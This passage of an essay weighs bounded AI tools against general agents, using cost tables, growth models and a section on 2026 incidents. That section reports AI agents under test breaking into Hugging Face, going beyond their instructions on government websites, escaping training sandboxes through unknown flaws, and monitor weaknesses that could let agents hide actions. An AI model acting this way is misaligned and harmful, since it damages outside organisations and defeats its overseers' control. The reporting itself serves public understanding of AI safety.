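They also have to explain why people paired with AI have tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) suggests this may be because a tool that tries and fails to automate a task also makes a bad collaborator, since it gets in the expert's way. If so, the experiments tested the wrong kind of tool. Researchers could check this by giving two groups the same model, one as an ordinary agent and one as a white-box agent, and comparing the quality of their work and the hours they spent on it.

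Success might not keep people involved in the work for long, though. An agent that can explain every step of a legal search could probably do the search without a person. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting records of how people do their jobs so they can automate those jobs.

### What a gross estimate leaves out

Estimates of what agents are worth often multiply the hours an agent saves by the worker's wage. Suppose an agent takes over a one-hour task from someone who costs $60 an hour. With invented but not outlandish figures, the sum might go like this:

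| Item | Per task |
|---|---|
| Labour saved if the agent always succeeded | $60 |
| Work redone by a person after failures (one task in five) | −$12 |
| Computing, including failed attempts | −$5 |
| Automatic monitoring | −$1 |
| Fifteen minutes of human review | −$15 |
| Accidents (one in 10,000 tasks, $100,000 each) | −$10 |
| Net saving | $17 |

Some evidence supports the monitoring figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. That estimate is for training and testing inside OpenAI, so a customer's costs could be quite different. The computing figure may be far too low for hard professional work, where the best agent on SemiAnalysis's benchmark cost about $430 per success.

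Review is the biggest cost, but a company can't simply cut it, because less review means more accidents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that misplaced trust lets one failure lead to others. For example, an attacker who hijacks an agent and has it send out confidential files can use them to damage the user's reputation or finances and to pick further victims. The paper concludes that nobody should develop agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance.

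In the table, the saving disappears if accidents happen once in about 3,700 tasks instead of once in 10,000. Few companies could tell those two rates apart before the first accident. If the damage falls on somebody else, the company will count a saving of $27 and use more agents than it should. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre wants would make the company count the $10 of expected damage too.

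### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing harmed another company when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models that reached real organisations during evaluations.

Other cases were milder. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents gathering information from federal websites went beyond their instructions over the summer. Some found developer keys at the Department of Education, and some reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents don't appear to have disclosed any non-public information. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about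 unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), though that figure probably includes both serious and trivial intrusions.

OpenAI stopped work twice. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it introduced stricter procedures. Forlini (2026) reports that staff must immediately pause the training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

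The second pause followed an incident in September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. As reported, the pause didn't cover less capable models or the use of a top model only to answer questions.

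The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the September pause began. OpenAI did not announce this until October 23. By then it had blocked internet access from its research environments and had teams of agents try to break out of them. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI says it fixed what they found.

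Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

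### Aguirre's restriction

Aguirre would stop much earlier. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he considers three properties of AI systems: competence, breadth and autonomy. He accepts systems that have one of them, such as an auction bot that acts on its own but only handles auctions. He thinks systems with two would need serious management, and that nobody should build a system that combines high levels of all three. He wants developers to take enormous care as they approach that point, and he would also cap the computing that goes into AI models.

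A system that acts on its own would need a guarantee, by which he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way. He hopes for mathematical proofs, for example that people can always shut a program down, but says researchers can currently prove only simple properties of short programs.

Limits on agency are hard to enforce, because a short program can turn a general-purpose model into an agent, and a government can't inspect every program that calls a model. Aguirre concedes that once a developer publishes a model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safety measures, so he wants strong restrictions on publication. A cap on computing power is easier to enforce, because training a leading model takes a large data centre. But it limits the model's competence at everything, including answering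 questions.

A rule about what companies may sell would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, or the September escape, which happened during training. Regulators would need access to what developers run internally, and they would have to decide how much competence, breadth and autonomy is too much.

Rivals may not wait either. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. He had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but not to stop development. Aguirre replies that superintelligence would take power away from whichever country built it, so the winner of the race would be the first to lose control. That should persuade a government that thinks nobody could control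 such a system, but one that expects to control it will see a decisive advantage and keep going.

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a week or two without waiting for its competitors, but they provide very little evidence about whether one could stop for ten years.

### What waiting costs

Aguirre argues that a long delay is worth accepting. If the world waits until it can build AGI safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, but a mistake made in a hurry could be permanent. He admits that cures for diseases will take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

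Delaying AGI could lead to a very large number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million preventable deaths, or nearly 4% of the world's population. If the danger is that AGI kills everybody, waiting would save more lives than it loses only if it lowered the chance of that by more than about four percentage points.

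Many people who worry about AI think the danger is far greater than that. Whether to wait ten years, though, depends on how much the wait would reduce the danger, and that depends on what researchers and governments do with the time. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would think the wait worthwhile even if it reduced the danger much less.

The calculation also assumes that medicine without AGI would save no additional lives. If bounded systems could prevent 80% of the same deaths in the meantime, the delay would cause 60 million deaths, and reducing the risk by less than one percentage point would justify it.

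## How much of the value bounded systems could supply

There is no accepted measurement of how much of AI's value bounded systems could supply, and the answer depends partly on what counts as value. Suppose a chatbot helps a chemist find a cheap pill that replaces a year of cancer treatment. The pill saves lives, and patients would pay far more than its price. But its maker may earn little revenue from it, and a country's measured output could fall at first because hospitals would sell less treatment. These measures of value already differ widely for chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American users alone gain about twelve times as much from chatbots as companies earn from consumers worldwide.

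Any estimate also needs a forecast. Nobody can observe what highly reliable general agents would add to the economy, because they don't exist yet.

### The stated positions

Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He says that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that narrow systems already outperform people at the tasks those systems do. In his view, the world has plenty of nuclear physicists and can give them better tools instead of building an artificial one. He gives no figure for the loss, and the tools he would permit include general-purpose models as well as narrow ones. He admits that cures would come later, so the loss could be large if measured in lives saved.

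In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published Tool AI Pathway, a scenario for 2035. It describes a world that gets many of the benefits people expect from AGI from systems with limited agency that assist people instead of acting on their own. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Aguirre. The institute calls it a starting point for criticism, not a prediction, so it can show that such a future is coherent but not how much value it would contain. Nearly all the experts reportedly preferred this future, at least for the near term. In a discussion of the announcement, a project member said that people mostly saw it as an interim solution that leaves open the option of building AGI later.

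Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much less hopeful about tools for scientists. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they respond to the heads of AI companies, who tend to name scientific research as AI's greatest benefit. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, private research accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett double the figure to allow for public research, which brings it to about a fifth of the growth. Half of the growth came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on researchers' labour. They conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work.

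The 20% figure probably understates research's contribution to growth. Companies buy more equipment per worker partly because research has made the equipment worth buying. In the standard growth model, with labour's share of output at 0.6, a technological gain of 0.4 points a year eventually raises output per worker by 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 points. Research would then account for about 35% of the growth, which is still a minority. Output also leaves out most of the value of a longer life to the person living it, and much of the hope for AI research is about medicine.

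Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about research, broad automation wouldn't necessarily require general agents, because thousands of bounded products could together automate a lot of work. But they do have agents in mind, since they advise AI companies to build systems that browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office jobs.

### What firms report so far

We can't yet tell from company accounts how much of AI's value bounded systems could supply. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people around the world in May and June 2026, and only 37% said that AI had affected their organisation's operating profit at all. That share had hardly changed in a year, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

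*The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026) reports that 40% of companies in a September 2025 Boston Consulting Group survey were getting material value from AI. Most of the applications they named were predictive, such as forecasting, rather than generative. This suggests that specialised bounded systems supplied a good part of the early benefit, although a count of applications doesn't show how much money each one made. A Wharton survey of generative AI found positive returns at 74% of firms, but one of its authors told Schatsky that the figure was best seen as reflecting the "vibe".

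Schatsky also interviewed executives about 22 generative AI applications they considered successful. In 91% of them, the AI did tasks that workers had done before, and in 64% it shortened a process. He found the executives through his own professional network and didn't ask for financial figures, so the interviews show how firms use AI but not how much they gain from it.

Profit is a poor measure of value. If every freight company uses AI to cut its planning costs by 10%, competition will push down prices. Customers will then get most of the benefit, and the companies may truthfully report that AI did not increase their profits.

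### Counting the affected tasks

Economists often estimate the effect of a technology from the tasks it makes cheaper. A rule named after the economist Charles Hulten gives the approximate gain:

gain in output ≈ share of total costs that the technology affects × cost saving on those tasks

If handling invoices accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and AI cuts that cost by 30%, output rises by about 0.6%. Multiplying the two percentages works well for small changes but becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

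In the best-known estimate of this kind, published in 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. He treated about 20% of American work, weighted by its cost, as exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that work within the decade, or 4.6% of all work. He then multiplied this share by an average cost saving of 14.4%, a figure suggested by experiments with early chatbots.

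Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten, which shows how much the result depends on the inputs. Acemoglu's inputs came from the chatbots of 2023, and he left out gains from new scientific discoveries.

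His exposure figures came from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated in 2023 what share of tasks a language model could help people do in at most half the time, without loss of quality. They put the share at about 15% with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% when they included software built on top of the model.

Most of that jump need not come from agency. The extra software could be a bounded system, such as a program that finds the right customer record, passes it to the model and shows the draft reply to a clerk. The jump mainly shows that a model is much more useful when it is connected to the data and programs that people use at work. The study measured which tasks AI could speed up, but not whether using it would save anybody money.

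### Helping with a task and taking it over

Newer studies separate AI that helps with a task from AI that takes it over. The 23% in Acemoglu's estimate came from a study of computer vision, and several of the researchers who did that study have since built a more detailed model. In this model, described in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), each firm chooses how accurate to make its AI, and people do whatever the AI can't. The researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products.

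Improving a system's accuracy gets more expensive as the accuracy rises. Suppose the first version of an inspection system handles 80% of a task, and each halving of the remainder costs ten times as much as the one before. Going from 80% to 90% saves ten percentage points of the labour, and going on to 95% saves half as much for ten times the cost. Most firms would stop somewhere before 100% and keep a few inspectors.

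Li and colleagues found that individual firms could profitably automate about 11% of such visual work, measured by pay, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if one supplier builds a system for everybody, because thousands of customers then split the development cost. Firms that adopt such a system typically automate most of the task.

These results are fairly favorable for bounded systems, because a shared inspection service is narrow and becomes worth building without any general agency. But the model treats work as a series of visual classifications with a known right answer, so it can't be used to estimate what an agent would be worth in a job where somebody first has to work out what to look at.

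Demirer, Horton and colleagues study chains of neighbouring tasks. They call a step augmented if a person checks the AI's result, and automated if the result goes straight into the next AI step. For example, a data scientist might ask for a report, and the AI might fetch the data, run the analysis and write the report. If the data scientist checks only the report, the first two steps are automated and the writing is augmented.

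Whether checking only the final result saves time depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose a task has three steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and every check takes ten minutes. If a person checks each step and has the AI repeat it until it is right, checking takes an average of 3 × 10 / 0.9 = 33 minutes. If the person checks only the final result and has the AI redo everything after a failure, all three steps succeed 73% of the time, so checking takes an average of 10 / 0.73 = 14 minutes. If each step succeeds only 50% of the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only the final result takes 80. Improvements in AI can therefore change little for a while and then suddenly make it worthwhile to hand over a whole block of work.

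Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. AI does neighbouring steps together much more often than would happen by chance, and it does fewer of the steps that suit it when they are scattered through a process. A simple count of exposed tasks, like the one in Acemoglu's estimate, can therefore be misleading.

The saving comes from removing human checks in the middle of the work, which a preset workflow can do as well as an agent. A general agent would have the advantage in linking steps whose order nobody knew in advance. The model also assumes that checking the final report takes no longer when AI has done the analysis as well. That seems optimistic, given that Wang and colleagues found agents inventing data.

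### Weak links

Hulten's rule treats the first task that AI takes over much like the last. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks this is badly wrong for large changes, because most work is a chain of tasks that depend on each other. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects the largest gains to come only when machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

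How much the remaining tasks hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. This measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is 0.5, total output *Y* follows a simple rule:

1/*Y* = *s*₁/*Y*₁ + *s*₂/*Y*₂ + … + *s*ₙ/*Y*ₙ

Each *s* is a task's share of total costs today, and each *Y* on the right is how much of that task gets done relative to today. If AI makes some tasks free, people can have as much of them as they like, so those terms shrink to zero. If the free tasks made up a share *f* of costs, the remaining terms add up to 1 − *f*, and output becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times what it was. This assumes that the workers who did the free tasks don't move to the others. The calculation is the same as Amdahl's law, with the remaining tasks in place of human approval.

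The general formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper is

(1/(1 − *f*)) ^ (*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

| Share of tasks that become free, by cost | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

In the middle column, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, which would be an enormous gain by historical standards. Bounded systems could supply much of that gain. But going from 90% to 99% of tasks adds 90 times today's output, and those nine percentage points probably include much of the irregular work that suits general agents best.

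Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is a reasonable value for *σ*. Most estimates of how easily firms can replace labour with capital fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that *σ* should be lower than that. They also note that the share of business income that pays for computing has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though chips have become vastly more powerful. This suggests that people can't use computing to replace everything else, even when it is abundant.

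Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of the economy. By their calculations, making all of it free would raise output by only 18% if *σ* is 0.3, and by half if *σ* is 0.5. They also estimate that perfect, free software would add only about 2% if *σ* is 0.5, since software makes up about 2% of output.

These calculations hold everything else fixed. If the displaced workers move to the tasks that still need people, the gains are much larger. With *σ* at 0.5, the multiple becomes the square of the earlier one, so making half of all tasks free would quadruple output. In reality, some workers would move, but others would take years or never move at all.

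Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will become. An economy with free cognitive labour might drop some of today's awkward tasks, just as email removed the need to carry most letters. The post expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, well above anything in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. That is one blogger's forecast, but the objection to fixed tasks is fair, and Jones and Tonetti suggest studying new kinds of goods in future work.

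Past automation is evidence that bounded systems can spread to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Nearly all of those machines were bounded, from combine harvesters to payroll programs. If businesses had only improved the machines they used for the tasks automated by 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. But people had to keep inventing new machines, and the increase of 48 percentage points took 73 years. Jones and Tonetti got the shares of tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic", so the figures are shaky.

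### An illustrative division for the near term

A worked example can show what an estimate of bounded systems' share of the value depends on. It uses the first section's two definitions of a bounded system. The strict definition covers only specialised systems, and the broad one adds general-purpose models that only answer queries, including those inside a preset workflow.

Every number in this table is an assumption, and none comes from a study. The savings are net of the cost of checking, failures and accidents.

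| System | Share of all costs it affects (assumed) | Saving on that work (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | 10% | 50% |
| General-purpose models that only answer | Another 30% | 30% |
| General agents, on the same work as the answering models | The same 30% | 50% |
| General agents, on work that the other systems can't help with | Another 10% | 50% |

Specialised systems cut total costs by 5%. Adding the answering models raises the saving to 14%, and adding general agents raises it to 25%. With *σ* at 0.5 and no movement of workers, output rises by 5.3%, 16.3% and 33.3% respectively. Bounded systems therefore supply 16% of the total output gain under the strict definition, which counts only specialised systems, and 49% under the broad one, which also counts the answering models.

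The next table shows how the 49% changes when one assumption at a time is raised or lowered by half. The agents' saving never goes below 30%, because an agent could always act as a chatbot.

| Assumption | Range | Bounded systems' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Work that specialised systems affect | 5% to 15% | 45% to 52% |
| Work that answering models and agents both affect | 15% to 45% | 47% to 49% |
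| Saving from answering models | 15% to 45% | 31% to 68% |
| Agents' saving on the same work | 30% to 75% | 34% to 69% |
| Extra work that only agents can do | 5% to 15% | 43% to 56% |

The result depends most on how much of an agent's saving people could get from answers alone. The amount of work that AI affects hardly matters, because it helps both kinds of system. The first quantity also has the poorest evidence. Perplexity's study, for example, compared its agent only with search. A better experiment would give similar teams the same model for several months, let only some of them use it as an agent, and count all the hours each team spent on checking and repairs.

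### An illustrative division for the long term

Bounded systems could supply only a small share of the gain if AI takes over most of the economy. Suppose, again purely as an assumption, that bounded systems under the broad definition could make 80% of tasks free, and that general agents could raise this to 95%. Output would be 5 times today's level without general agents and 20 times with them. Bounded systems would do 84% of the automated tasks but supply 21% of the gain in output (4 / 19). Under the strict definition, if specialised systems made 30% of tasks free, they would supply about 2% of the gain.

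| Change to the assumptions | Output with bounded systems only | Output with general agents too | Bounded systems' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 20 times | 21% |
| *σ* is 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 2.0 times | 3.6 times | 38% |
| AI makes tasks ten times cheaper, not free | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 44% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | 25 times | 400 times | 6% |
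| Agents reach only 90% of tasks | 5 times | 10 times | 44% |
| Agents reach 99% of tasks | 5 times | 100 times | 4% |

The most important assumption here is how many of the last tasks agents can do. Raising that figure from 90% to 99% cuts bounded systems' share from 44% to 4%, even though bounded systems are just as good in both cases. People may keep doing some of those last tasks whatever AI can do. Jones and Tonetti suggest, as examples, running a kindergarten class and comforting a confused patient with dementia at night.

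The benefit may also be better measured by well-being than by output. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's well-being, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 matters as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, and a twentyfold increase is 4.3. By that measure, bounded systems would supply 54% of the benefit instead of 21%, if everyone shared equally in the growth. Someone who cares mainly about living standards can therefore accept the weak-link model and still side with Aguirre.

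The 80% could rise over time, since people could keep building bounded systems for the remaining tasks. A society without general agents might still reach 95%, perhaps decades later. Its loss would then come from a delay like the one Aguirre accepts.

### Research that speeds itself up

All of this could matter much less than the possibility that AI automates AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose AI researchers make AI software twice as efficient, so that the same computers can run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it will take only three-quarters as long. A first doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one of 9 months, then one of less than 7, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, each will take longer than the one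 before.

Epoch AI considered such an explosion about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But AI research also needs experiments, which are a weak link because they require computing power. Erdil and Barnett borrow an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of labour and capital in manufacturing and conclude that the process would stop after less than a tenfold improvement. The weak-link formula gives a similar result. If experiments account for half the cost of research, unlimited free researchers would multiply research output by 2 to the power 0.7/0.3, or about five. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself, and if it is 1 or higher, this limit disappears.

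Results from models of the whole economy differ in the same way. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their usual rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. (Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but also that growth is extremely fast.) *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

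Even a small chance of this can account for most of the estimated value. Suppose there is a 5% chance that general agents raise output a thousandfold and a 95% chance that they raise it twentyfold. Expected output is then 69 times today's, and the thousandfold case contributes 50 of that 69, or 72%. If value is measured in doublings of income instead, the thousandfold case contributes only 11%. People who agree on the odds may therefore still disagree about whether to build general agents, because they differ on how much extreme wealth is worth. An explosion would also bring the dangers that make Aguirre want to wait.

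Research may be able to speed up a lot without general agents. Epoch AI lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and Erdil and Barnett judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only six of them. The others involve handling samples, using instruments or directing long studies. Erdil and Barnett infer that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. But researchers can give bounded systems the tasks that suit them and do the rest themselves, as METR found Anthropic's researchers largely doing.

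How much those people slow research down depends on the other bottlenecks. Suppose human decisions make up 10% of the cost of research, experiments make up 50%, and bounded systems make the remaining 40% free. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research output rises to 1.67 times its original level. Replacing the people with general agents raises it only to 2 times, because the experiments still cost as much as before. If experiments made up only 1% of the cost and bounded systems covered 89%, replacing the people would raise output from about 9 times its original level to 100 times. General agents would therefore add most in fields like mathematics, where experiments cost almost nothing, and least in fields like battery testing, where a cell still takes six months to wear out.
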